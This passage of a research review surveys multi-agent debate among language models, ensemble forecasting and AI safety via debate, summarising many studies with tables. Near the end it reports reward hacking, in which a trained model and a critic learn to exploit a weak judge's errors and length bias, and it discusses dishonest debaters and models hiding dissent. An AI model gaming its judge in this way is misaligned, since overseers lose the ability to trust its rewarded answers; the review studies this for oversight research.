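Choi and colleagues gave a theoretical explanation for this disappointing record. In their model, each agent has some amount of belief in each possible answer, and every answer it reads increases its belief in that answer.

Suppose five agents each have an urn of five balls, three marked with the right answer and two with a wrong one. To answer, an agent draws a ball and puts it back, so it is right 60% of the time. Every agent then adds one ball to its urn for each of the five answers, including its own. Each urn now has eight right balls out of ten if all five answers were right, or three out of ten if all were wrong.

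The average over all possible outcomes takes four steps:

1. An urn contains n balls, of which a are right, so the agent is right with probability p = a/n.
2. All N agents have the same p, so the expected number of right answers in a round is Np.
3. After the agents add these answers to their urns, the expected share of right balls is (a + Np)/(n + N).
4. Since a = np, this share equals p(n + N)/(n + N), which is p.

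The expected probability of a right answer is therefore the same after every round. Mathematicians call this a martingale. An individual debate can move towards the right answer or away from it, but these shifts cancel out across many debates.

Voting raises accuracy. If five agents are independently right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68.3% of the time. Exchanging answers before the vote doesn't add to this gain, and in the urn example it lowers the majority's accuracy to 66.7%, averaged over the possible urns. This happens because all five urns have the same contents after one round, so an unlucky set of first answers misleads every agent at once.

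The proof assumes that all agents start out equally likely to be right, that each agent sees everyone's answers, and that an answer counts the same whatever argument comes with it. Choi and colleagues give examples in which the result can fail because the agents form a line or a ring and see only their neighbours' answers.

The third assumption matters most. The agents in the model count answers and ignore arguments, so the theorem shows what happens to a group that gives arguments no weight, not that arguments are useless. The agent that moved from 225 to 595 gems was apparently doing more than counting, because its group of two had no majority to follow.

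### Accuracy round by round

The model predicts that the average accuracy of individual agents will not change during a debate. The table gives results, in percent, for five copies of Qwen2.5 7B that all read one another's answers.

| Task | One agent alone | Average agent after round 1 | Average agent after round 5 | Vote without debate | Vote after round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 54.0 | 49.4 | 99.0 | 67.0 |
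| School mathematics | 87.1 | 77.4 | 72.9 | 94.0 | 83.3 |
| Formal logic | 49.1 | 49.4 | 40.5 | 54.0 | 47.6 |
| Professional medicine | 78.7 | 80.2 | 80.2 | 79.4 | 80.5 |
| Completing a passage | 78.8 | 79.0 | 78.7 | 80.3 | 80.0 |
| Common-sense questions | 81.5 | 82.3 | 83.4 | 83.0 | 84.3 |
| Predicting which reply people prefer | 47.7 | 46.1 | 45.6 | 48.7 | 50.7 |

On the last four tasks, individual accuracy stayed within about two points of its starting level, as the theory predicts. It fell on the first three, by 32 points in arithmetic, 14 in school mathematics and 9 in formal logic. Choi and colleagues describe accuracy as essentially flat across rounds, but their plot starts after the first exchange, when most of the loss in arithmetic had already occurred. A second small model, Llama 3.1 8B, also lost 8 to 10 points in arithmetic and school mathematics in the first exchange.

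The theory is therefore roughly right for knowledge questions but too favourable to debate for calculation. In a debate, one agent's calculation error can spread to agents that had the right answer, whereas in a vote those agents would have outvoted the mistaken one. Debate still beat voting on three of the seven tasks, by one to two points. With three copies of GPT-4, the two methods scored within 1.6 points of each other on four benchmarks. Ferreira and colleagues also found a near tie in their matched comparison of debate with nine votes.

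The researchers also tested an ideal debate in which any agent that gave the right answer kept it from then on. After five rounds, this version averaged 82.9% across the seven tasks, compared with 76.9% for the vote. Agents therefore often produce the right answer and then abandon it. But the ideal version needs the answer key, and anyone with the key could also pick the right answer from independent samples. Two practical versions used the majority's answer in place of the key and reached about 76% at best, slightly less than the vote.

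### Varied starting answers and stated confidence

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, accept the martingale result for ordinary debate and propose two ways to avoid it. One changes the answers agents start from, and the other changes how much weight each answer gets.

For the first, they draw ten answers and choose five that include as many different answers as possible. The chance that at least one of the five was right rose from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5 7B, and from 74% to 90% for Llama 3.1 8B. But the same selection can dilute a correct majority. If eight of the ten answers are right and the other two are different mistakes, the five will include both mistakes, and the share of right answers falls from 80% to 60%. The accompanying theorem assumes that debates succeed more often when they start from more distinct answers, which is the point in dispute.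 In ordinary debates, the correlation between the variety of starting answers and the gain from debating was only 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama.

In the second change, each agent attaches a confidence from 0 to 10 to its answer. In the urn model, answers given with more confidence now add more balls. Suppose 60% of answers are right, and the average confidence is 8 for right answers and 6 for wrong ones. Right answers then add 4.8 units of weight for every 2.4 from wrong ones. That is two-thirds of the added weight, so the expected belief in the right answer rises from round to round. This works only if agents are more confident when they are right, so Zhu and colleagues trained the models to state calibrated confidence and to use the confidence of others.

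The next table gives their results in percent. Graduate science questions were not part of the training.

| Model and task | Vote | Varied start | Confidence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, school mathematics | 90.8 | 92.0 | 91.0 | 93.2 |
| Qwen, 57 academic subjects | 76.4 | 74.3 | 76.9 | 76.9 |
| Qwen, graduate science | 33.5 | 33.4 | 35.0 | 36.1 |
| Llama, school mathematics | 87.0 | 86.3 | 88.2 | 89.0 |
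| Llama, 57 academic subjects | 71.1 | 68.7 | 72.0 | 71.3 |
| Llama, graduate science | 29.0 | 32.1 | 35.2 | 35.2 |

Confidence improved results in every row, by up to six points. A varied start alone lowered accuracy on the broad academic test for both models, as expected where the majority is usually right.

These gains do not yet show that debate beats voting. The varied start drew ten answers before the debate began, and the confidence results come from models with extra training. The comparison also lacked a vote that weighted independent answers by their confidence. Such a vote would use the same signal without letting the agents read one another's answers, so comparing it with debate could show whether reading them helps.

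### Better individual answers, the same vote

An agent may change its answer simply because it is asked again. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, separated this effect from the influence of other agents. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 difficult academic questions and disagreed on about a fifth of them, even at temperature 0. Each agent then answered the disputed questions again under three separate conditions: rethinking alone, seeing the other agents' answers, and seeing both their answers and their reasoning.

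| Condition | Individual accuracy on disputed questions | Majority vote on all questions | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 36.9% | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Thinking again alone | 42.2% | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Others' answers | 44.5% | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Others' answers and reasoning | 45.9% | 77.35% | 7,019 |

When agents reconsidered their answers alone, they changed 37% of them, so counting every change in a debate as persuasion would greatly overstate how often agents persuade each other. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading other agents' reasoning raised individual accuracy by 3.7 points but left the accuracy of the majority vote unchanged, because it corrected 107 wrong majorities and made 107 right ones wrong. It also used 57% more tokens.

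Individual accuracy can rise without affecting the vote because many corrections happen on questions where the right answer already has a majority. If the right answer leads by three to two and the two dissenters adopt it, individual accuracy on that question rises from 60% to 100%, but the group's answer stays the same. Corrections matter most when the right answer is in the minority, but they are also hardest to get then. In a controlled test, Hao and colleagues chose what the other four agents answered. An agent was right 5.6% of the time when none of the four gave the right answer, 14.0% when one did, 61.2% when two did and 89.2% when three did. Agents responded to the number of others giving an answer much as the urn model assumes.

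Arguments do influence agents, including bad arguments. In one test, another agent proposed a wrong answer to GPT-4o in cases that were chosen because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64% of the time when it came without an argument, and 87% of the time when it came with a plausible but false one. Two other models were harder to mislead, but false arguments also made them adopt wrong answers more often. Telling agents to judge for themselves suppressed helpful changes as well as harmful ones and did not detectably improve accuracy.

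### Hostile replies and unchanged positions

An instruction to argue harder may change only the tone of a debate. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, gave committees of two or three models 50 survey questions about political and social issues. In each turn, a model received an instruction to seek common ground, an instruction to stress-test another model's position, or neither. It replied, reported how far it agreed with the message it was answering, and gave its current answer to the survey question.

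Models reported strong agreement in 71 to 96% of replies under friendly instructions, depending on the committee, and in 10 to 19% under hostile instructions. A separate model that judged only the text mostly confirmed these reports, so the replies under hostile instructions really were more critical. But Qian found that models' first and last answers chose the same option in 92 to 97% of cases. In one debate, a model with hostile instructions attacked two of its partner's reasons for valuing university education equally for boys and girls. The partner accepted both criticisms and rewrote its explanation but kept its answer.

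These questions have no right answers, so the experiment cannot show whether the models should have changed their answers. It does show that a transcript full of objections is poor evidence that a debate has tested the answer. The second premise, that telling a model to oppose changes its errors and not only its wording, fails here. Experimenters need to record each agent's answer before and after every turn, as well as what it says about the other side.

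Objections may still matter to an agent facing a unanimous group. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adapted Solomon Asch's experiments, in which actors unanimously gave a wrong answer before the real participant spoke. A model that had correctly named Peterhouse as the oldest college in Cambridge switched to King's College after several invented participants gave that answer. Models conformed more in larger groups and on questions where their initial confidence was low.

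Adding one participant who gave a different wrong answer reduced conformity. The effect was strong in the two models most prone to conform, Gemma 2 and Llama 3, and weaker in Mistral and Qwen2. An extra wrong answer can therefore help the right one in a conversation, by breaking the unanimity that leads a model to conform, though it can't in a vote.

That is some support for giving one agent in a debate the role of dissenter. But Zhu and colleagues limited the factual questions to those the model had answered correctly on its own. The dissenter therefore recovered some of the accuracy lost in the group, and answering independently would have avoided that loss.

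### Dissent that agents withhold

An agent can state the majority's answer while giving a different one in private. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, built a model of debate around this behaviour. In the model, the share of agents that are right at the start and the withholding rate c determine the group's outcome. The withholding rate is how often an agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway.

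The important case is a group that starts with a wrong majority, since a vote would then fail. Consider a few right agents among many wrong ones. Each right agent hides its view with probability c, and if it does so, it comes to believe the majority's answer with probability a. Otherwise it speaks up. Let γ be the rate at which open dissent moves agents from wrong to right, minus the rate at which it moves them from right to wrong. The number of right agents is then multiplied in each round by

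1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

The right minority grows if this factor is above 1, which happens when c is below a critical rate:

c* = γ/(γ + a)

With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the critical withholding rate is about 0.55. The minority initially grows by 16% a round if agents hide 40% of their disagreements, and shrinks by 17% a round if they hide 70%. When open dissent does as much harm as good, γ is zero and the minority cannot grow at any withholding rate, which agrees with the neutral exchange in the urn model.

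To measure these rates, Mansuri and colleagues asked agents for a public statement in each round and, in a separate query, for an answer the agents were told nobody else would see. They tested nine models on tasks where each agent had different clues and the group had to combine them to find the answer. Telling agents to answer honestly lowered the withholding rate, and telling them to value cohesion raised it. The further a group's withholding rate was above its critical rate, the less the group gained from discussion. The same pattern appeared on two of three other benchmarks. On the third, which requires several steps of reasoning, open dissent did more harm than good.

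Forcing agents always to state the majority's answer nearly eliminated the gain from discussion, which is good evidence that withholding causes some of the loss. Forcing them never to state it helped only GPT-4o mini, whose public and private answers had differed. The other three models in that test already gave the same answer in public and in private.

Reasoning models withheld less information, but they more readily changed their private answers to match the majority's, which lowered their critical rate. They also tended to share clues that supported their own answer and withhold those that pointed to the right one. Switching reasoning off increased the gain from discussion. Telling these models to disclose evidence against their own answers might help more than telling them to disagree, though the experiment did not test this.

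The private answers are only answers to a different prompt, and may not show what a model "believes" in any deeper sense. The model of debate also leaves out the content of the clues. Groups that began with a wrong majority recovered more often than it predicted, and they did so when a hidden clue entered the discussion. A vote cannot pool clues this way, so discussion has an advantage when agents know different things, but copies of one model that have all read the same exam question have no such clues to share.

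## Disagreement between different models

Telling one copy of a model to disagree with another gives it no new knowledge. Models from different companies learned from partly different data by different methods, so their answers can differ without being told to disagree. If their mistakes also differ, combining their answers should reduce the error shared by all of one model's answers, which sampling that model repeatedly does not remove.

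### Why the third-best forecaster was the hardest to replace

Aitchison and colleagues, who work at the forecasting company Mantic, studied how to allocate five forecasts per question when several models are available. They used 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 tournament on Metaculus, a forecasting website. One was whether Greenland's government would announce a date for an independence referendum before July. Five models each forecast every question three times: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of gpt-oss-120b with extra training in forecasting.

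The researchers then scored all 101 possible teams of five forecasts drawn from the five models, with at most three from any one model. The best team had two forecasts from the retrained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. To measure how much each model in that team mattered, they found the best team without it and recorded the drop in score. On their scale, always answering 50% earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100.

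| Excluded model | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | about 1.7 |
| Retrained gpt-oss-120b | about 0.6 |
| GPT-5 | under 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | under 0.1 |

Grok was only the third-best forecaster on its own. But Gemini, GPT-5 and Kimi gave such similar probabilities that they were interchangeable, while Grok's differed more from theirs.

The effect is small, since losing 1.7 points equals a rise in log loss of about 0.012. Aitchison and colleagues also chose the best team on the same 113 questions they used to score it, and they give no confidence intervals, so even Grok's first place in the table is uncertain. The limit of three forecasts per model excluded the most obvious alternative, five forecasts from the best single model. A separate test partly addresses this omission. Mixing GPT-5 with Gemini in any proportion gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two, while shifting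 weight to the retrained model gained about 2.7.

### How weak a useful partner can be

Suppose two models estimate a quantity. The better one has a mean squared error of A and the other has a mean squared error of B. If each model's errors average zero and the correlation between them is r, the mean squared error of the plain average is

(A + B + 2r√(AB))/4

Averaging therefore improves on the better model only if B + 2r√(AB) is less than 3A. The next table uses invented figures, with A set to 1.

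| Second model | B | r | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good, with very similar errors | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Slightly worse, with less similar errors | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.84 |
| Much worse, with nearly unrelated errors | 4.0 | 0.2 | 1.45 |

A slightly less accurate model can be a more useful partner than an equally accurate one, as Grok apparently was. But if the partner is too inaccurate, even a low correlation between the two models can't make up for it.

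*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models on 150 markets at Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on events. The models forecast each market at five points between its opening and closing. They could search the web but could not see the price. Intellect-3's errors were the least correlated with the market's (0.19), but its Brier score was 53% worse than the market's. The best pair was the two most accurate models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5. Averaging their forecasts reduced the shortfall against the market to 4.1%, from 6.8% for Claude alone, but no pair beat the market overall.

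A correlation of 0.19 also makes the errors look more independent than they are. The outcome of a yes-or-no event is 0 or 1, so two forecasts between those values always err in the same direction. Lee and colleagues therefore correlated the sizes of the errors, so their figures cannot go into the formula above. They also compared each model with the market, not with the other models. By this measure, a newer Grok model, 4.1-fast, had the errors most like the market's, so a model that adds variety to one team may not do so in another.

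### Two weaker models against a stronger one

Peng and colleagues set a harder test, in which a pair of weaker forecasters had to match or beat a stronger one outside the pair. They arranged 70 forecasters from ForecastBench in 16 overlapping groups, which gave 1,121 such pairs.

A simple average matched or beat the group's strongest forecaster for only 6% of the pairs. When the researchers learned the weights from half of the questions and tested them on the other half, the share rose to 28%. At least one such pair succeeded in 11 of the 16 groups, but the groups averaged about 70 pairs each, so some pairs may have succeeded by luck. Adding a third, fourth or fifth member brought little gain.

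The learned weights did not have to add up to one, so they could also correct forecasts that were generally too high or too low. This may help explain why, with learned weights, 69% of the pairs had an expected calibration error no worse than the strongest forecaster's. A team of different models thus benefits from a record of past forecasts, which shows how much to trust each member.

### One answer each, or many from one model

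Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the Machines*, compared variety between models with variety within one model. They showed three older vision models 100 photographs of people, 100 of small objects and 100 of products sold on Amazon, and asked for a weight or a price. For the people and the objects, each model answered 75 times at five temperatures. The researchers also took one answer from each model at temperature 0.

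The median of those three single answers beat 68% of individual answers on average. Collecting many answers at different temperatures cost more and did not improve the results significantly. For one photograph, two models' estimates of the person's weight were too low and the third was too high, so the median was the higher of the two low estimates. A single model sometimes beat the median on one task, but no model was best on every task.

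This result is clearer evidence than most for using different models, because the trio used far fewer answers than the repeated samples did. New information also helped, as telling the models a product's title cut the trio's average error on prices from 88% to 45%.

### Mistakes that different models share

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, give the main reason to expect less from combining different models. They collected 25 answers per question from each of five open-weight models, so a vote across all five included 125 answers. The questions covered facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events. No method of combining the answers, including weighting them by confidence, consistently beat a single answer.

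When several models got a competition mathematics problem wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Shared knowledge explains only part of this. When researchers showed models a string of 32 random characters and made them choose A, B, C or D, some pairs agreed more often than chance, with a correlation of up to 0.35. There was no right answer, so the models must also have similar tendencies in how they choose.

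The evidence on shared errors is stronger than the evidence that voting fails. On the questions about future events, single answers were right about half the time, so the models probably had no useful information to pool. The expert questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, whose makers discarded questions that leading models had answered correctly. Models will share errors on questions selected this way, and the set had only 35 questions.

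One of the common-sense results is hard to believe. GPT-OSS-120B's individual answers were right 65.0% of the time, but its majority answer was right on only 41.2% of questions. Even if every individual answer to those questions was right, about 40% of the answers must have been right on the questions where the majority was wrong. Correct answers are unlikely to fall just short of a majority that often, and a scoring problem is a simpler explanation.

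Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also found that models were better at predicting other models' answers than at judging whether an answer was right. They suggest using these predictions to flag questions where a shared mistake would have serious consequences, and then looking for outside evidence.

### Letting different models confer

Different models can also read one another's reasoning before choosing a final answer. The theorem that debate leaves expected accuracy unchanged assumes that all agents are initially equally likely to be right, which is often not true of different models.

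Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested this with 202 questions from the tournament that Aitchison and colleagues used. Their procedure had three steps:

1. Three models each forecast the question alone.
2. Each model read all three forecasts and the reasoning behind them, reviewed the arguments, and forecast again.
3. The researchers took the median of the three forecasts from each round and compared the two medians.

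Each group consisted of either GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, or three copies of one of these models. In half of the conditions, all members received the same background information, and in the other half, each received a different part of it. The table shows log loss, where lower is better.

| Group | Information | Before | After | Change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
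| Three different models | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Three copies | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |
| Three copies | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |

The one significant result would not remain significant after a standard correction for four tests, which requires a p-value below 0.0125. The contrast between mixed groups and copies is more persuasive. With shared information, their changes differ by 0.040, and the published spreads imply a standard error of roughly 0.016. Schneider and Schramm did not test that contrast.

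Calibration showed no clear change. Schneider and Schramm judged it by looking at curves and did not calculate a calibration error, so a small effect in either direction is possible. They also learned little from comparing shared with divided information, because the extra information did not make the models' first forecasts significantly more accurate.

No model was told to oppose the others. The prompt for their first, independent forecasts was a modified version of Metaculus's standard template, in which a model describes one scenario that ends in "no" and one that ends in "yes" before giving a probability. The models therefore probably already considered both sides to some extent in those forecasts.

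### Jars, conference papers and football

Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, put three small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) in a simulated chat room. Each model first answered alone, then exchanged messages of a few words with the others for up to ten rounds. The models were instructed to try to reach a consensus and were not assigned sides.

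In one task the models estimated the number of plastic disks in a jar from a photograph. In another they rated papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, and the researchers compared the ratings with the conference's decisions. In a third they forecast group winners and knockout matches at the 2026 football World Cup before each round began. The next table compares each group's consensus with the average of its members' first answers. The last column names the company whose model, working alone, was more accurate than the mixed groups.

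| Task | Items | Average gain from conferring (standard deviations) | More accurate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disks in a jar | 14 | 0.40 | Google |
| Conference papers | 100 | 0.25 | Anthropic |
| World Cup | 44 | 0.29 | Google |

On the jars, a typical consensus was off by a factor of about 2.5, compared with 2.8 for the average of the first answers. Showing the models one another's numbers without a conversation also helped, but less.

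The researchers tested groups of three copies of the same model on the jars and on 20 papers, and found no significant gain on either. They did not test copies on football.

The World Cup forecasts were about as accurate as Polymarket prices, although the models had no search tool and their training data ended at least ten months before the tournament. But 44 events are too few to rule out a useful difference in accuracy. The study's p-values of around 10⁻⁸³ also overstate the certainty of some of its other results, because they come from counting repeated resamples of the same answers as new data. Anchoring experiments by two of the same researchers had the same problem.

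In all three tasks, one model working alone was more accurate than the mixed groups. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues point out that the most accurate model changed from task to task, so nobody could have picked it in advance. This is a good reason to use a mixed group on an unfamiliar kind of question, but someone with a record of the models' past answers to similar questions could choose the best model instead.

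The changing leader also suggests that the gains may arise because the other models in a group tend to move toward the better model's answer. The consensus would then be closer to that answer than an equal average would be. Copies of one model cannot gain this way because none is better than the rest. An average that gives more weight to the model with the better record might do as well as a conversation, but the study did not test this.

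### More computing, or better computing?

Neither study of deliberation controlled for the amount of computation used. Schneider and Schramm compared a process that produced six forecasts with the median of its first three. A matched control would take the median of six independent forecasts, two from each model. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues matched the number of opening answers, but a conversation could add as many as 30 messages, each with its own hidden reasoning.

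The mixed persona teams in the experiments by Ferreira, Liu and Zheng also beat a single answer, but they lost to a vote over nine answers. Deliberation among different models might lose to such a vote too.

On the jars, averaging 12 consensus estimates was more accurate than averaging 36 independent ones. Further answers from the same three models would probably add very little beyond those 36, so the conversations seem to have reduced an error that sampling could not. The persona teams had less to gain because their members were all copies of one model and shared its errors.

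Besides extra samples, the same budget might buy a news search or one answer from a larger model, and either could improve a forecast more than a conversation among small models does.

### Disagreeing with a market

A single model's disagreement with a market price can also be real. The models tested by Lee and colleagues did not see the prices, so they could not deliberately oppose them. Claude Opus 4.5 differed from the price by more than 20 percentage points in 303 of its 750 forecasts. The table shows how often Claude was more accurate than the price in those cases.

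| Market price | Strong disagreements | Claude won | Claude's Brier score against the market's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 60% | 68 | 80.9% | 48% better |
| 30 to 40% or 60 to 70% | 52 | 65.4% | 17% better |
| Below 10% or above 90% | 81 | 19.8% | 72% worse |

A price near 50% may mean that few informed people have traded yet, in which case a model with a search tool can still find information the price doesn't reflect. Prices near 0% or 100% usually reflect more information. Timing made a similar difference across all of Claude's forecasts. Its Brier score was 17% better than the market's just after the markets opened and 83% worse just before they closed.

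The last row of the table is weaker evidence against Claude than it appears. When the price is below 10% or above 90%, a forecast can differ from it by 20 points only by giving the unlikely outcome a higher probability than the market does. Claude therefore beat the market only when the unlikely outcome happened. That was about 16 of the 81 cases, whereas the prices implied about eight at most. Claude's disagreement with the market may have been partly informative, but its forecasts moved much too far from the price. A smaller adjustment might have beaten the market, though Lee and colleagues did not test one.

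These figures have no confidence intervals, and the same market can appear in the table up to five times. Even so, they suggest a sensible starting rule, to take a model's strong disagreement seriously when the market is undecided and to look for what the model has missed when the market is nearly certain. The rule depends on the model disagreeing because of its evidence, so it would not work for a model told to be contrarian.

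### AI forecasters and skilled humans

In the latest comparison, AI forecasters were almost level with professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every AI system.

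Results from ForecastBench are similar. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that comparing them with forecasts on newer questions requires a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment sells the services of superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new round of human forecasts for the autumn. The Metaculus tournament avoids the problem because people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season.

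The leading forecasting systems are usually specialized products that add searches and several forecasts to a general model. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them.

Many of these systems already combine different models. Cassi AI's system, which led ForecastBench in July, generates forecasts with an ensemble, and another model then analyses the reasoning to produce the final forecast. The highest-placed open-source entry in Metaculus's spring tournament included Grok because its forecasts correlated only weakly with those of the other models.

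Combining AI systems helps only while the added systems are good. In Metaculus's analysis of the spring tournament, the best AI system scored 4.51 points below the professionals. Teams of two to ten systems scored about 2 points below them, and larger teams did worse. In the summer tournament, a team of the ten best systems trailed the professionals by 0.26 points, while a team of all 274 trailed by 12.08.

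## Advocates before a judge, and motivated reasoning

In the debates described so far, the debaters usually gave the final answer themselves. In a courtroom, each advocate defends a fixed side, and a judge with no side to defend decides. The judge doesn't have to agree with anyone, but the outcome now depends heavily on the fourth premise, that whoever combines the views keeps the information in them. A judge can lose that information by rewarding eloquence, favouring whichever side it reads first, or failing to understand either side.

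### Why a lie should be hard to defend

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate before a human judge as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two agents answer a question, then take turns making short statements. The judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, and training rewards each agent only for winning. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

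"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two debaters advising a traveller on where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller doesn't have to compare every destination, because each debater has a reason to find the best objection to the other's last point.

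A mathematical example shows how much a weak judge could learn this way. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below one million, and the judge can test a single number but can't count them all. Alice must also say how many are in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two smaller counts is wrong too, and Bob identifies a wrong one. Alice then splits that half the same way. After about 20 rounds, their disagreement is down to one number, which the judge can test. By similar reasoning, a judge limited to quick checks could in principle settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

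These results assume perfect debaters. The original scheme could also require the honest side to run an impossibly long computation. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which the honest side needs only a manageable (polynomial) number of steps, even against a dishonest side that uses exponentially many.

Irving and colleagues acknowledged that whether judges can detect lies in practice is an empirical question. In their small test, two agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. But the agents could reveal only genuine pixels, while debaters who use language can also make false statements.

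### A judge who cannot read the story

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate in natural language. Two copies of a model read a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens, and each defended a different answer to a question about it. The judge read only their arguments and quotations, not the story itself. A program marked quotations as verified if they matched the text.

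The main comparison was with consultancy, in which a single model defends one answer and the judge questions it. The consultant defended the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. Both procedures had three rounds and a 900-word limit, so debate did not benefit from extra text. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer out of two.

| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
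|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 48% | 60% |
| One advocate (consultancy) | 54% | 78% |
| Two opposed advocates (debate) | 76% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time. People were also better calibrated after debates than after consultancies.

Outperforming consultancy is weak evidence for debate, because half of the consultants have to argue for something false and nobody contradicts them. Khan and colleagues found stronger evidence when they made the advocates more persuasive by having them draft several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This raised the judge's accuracy in debates, because the debater with the right answer gained more from it than the opponent did, but it lowered accuracy in consultancies.

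The setting favors the honest side, which can quote the story, while a liar has to explain those quotations away. The advantage shrinks when the judge can read the story too. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) write in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that this suggests some of the gain comes from debaters finding evidence for the judge rather than from better checking of arguments.

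In 2024 Zachary Kenton and others extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem. Debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone, according to the summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

### When the judge sees the same evidence

Elasky and colleagues looked for when debate still helps such a judge. A strong model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. The same model, acting as a critic, read the solution and either agreed or disagreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. They compared this setup with one in which the proposer argued alone.

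The table shows the change in macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to the judge's performance on right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change with a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
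| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

In the first three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. The share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right ones they rejected hardly changed. In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge. After the critique, the judge also checked the solution less often and treated the critic's opinion as evidence. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairings. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided nearly all of the benefit.

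Unlike a devil's advocate, this critic is not told to object, so its disagreement is itself informative. In the main comparison, the debate also has one more participant than the proposer arguing alone, so some of the gain may come from having any second opinion.

Developers can also use a judge's verdicts as rewards in training, as Irving and his co-authors intended. This risks reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit the judge's errors instead of giving better answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. When the judge saw only the solution, rewards kept rising after accuracy began to fall.

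The researchers then added a critic, which received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed 45% of the gap. The debate version also used a quarter of the usual learning rate, which may explain some of the delay in reward hacking.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques kept getting longer and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also ruled out detailed objections. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restraints "hacking the judge is probably the default result".

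### People changed their minds more usefully than models did

Carro and colleagues compared human judges with model judges on ten topics in science and technology that few people know well. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only funded exploratory research. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. By design, about half of the human judges began with a false belief about the general topic. The table shows how often judges chose the true statement.

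| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, after hearing one advocate | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
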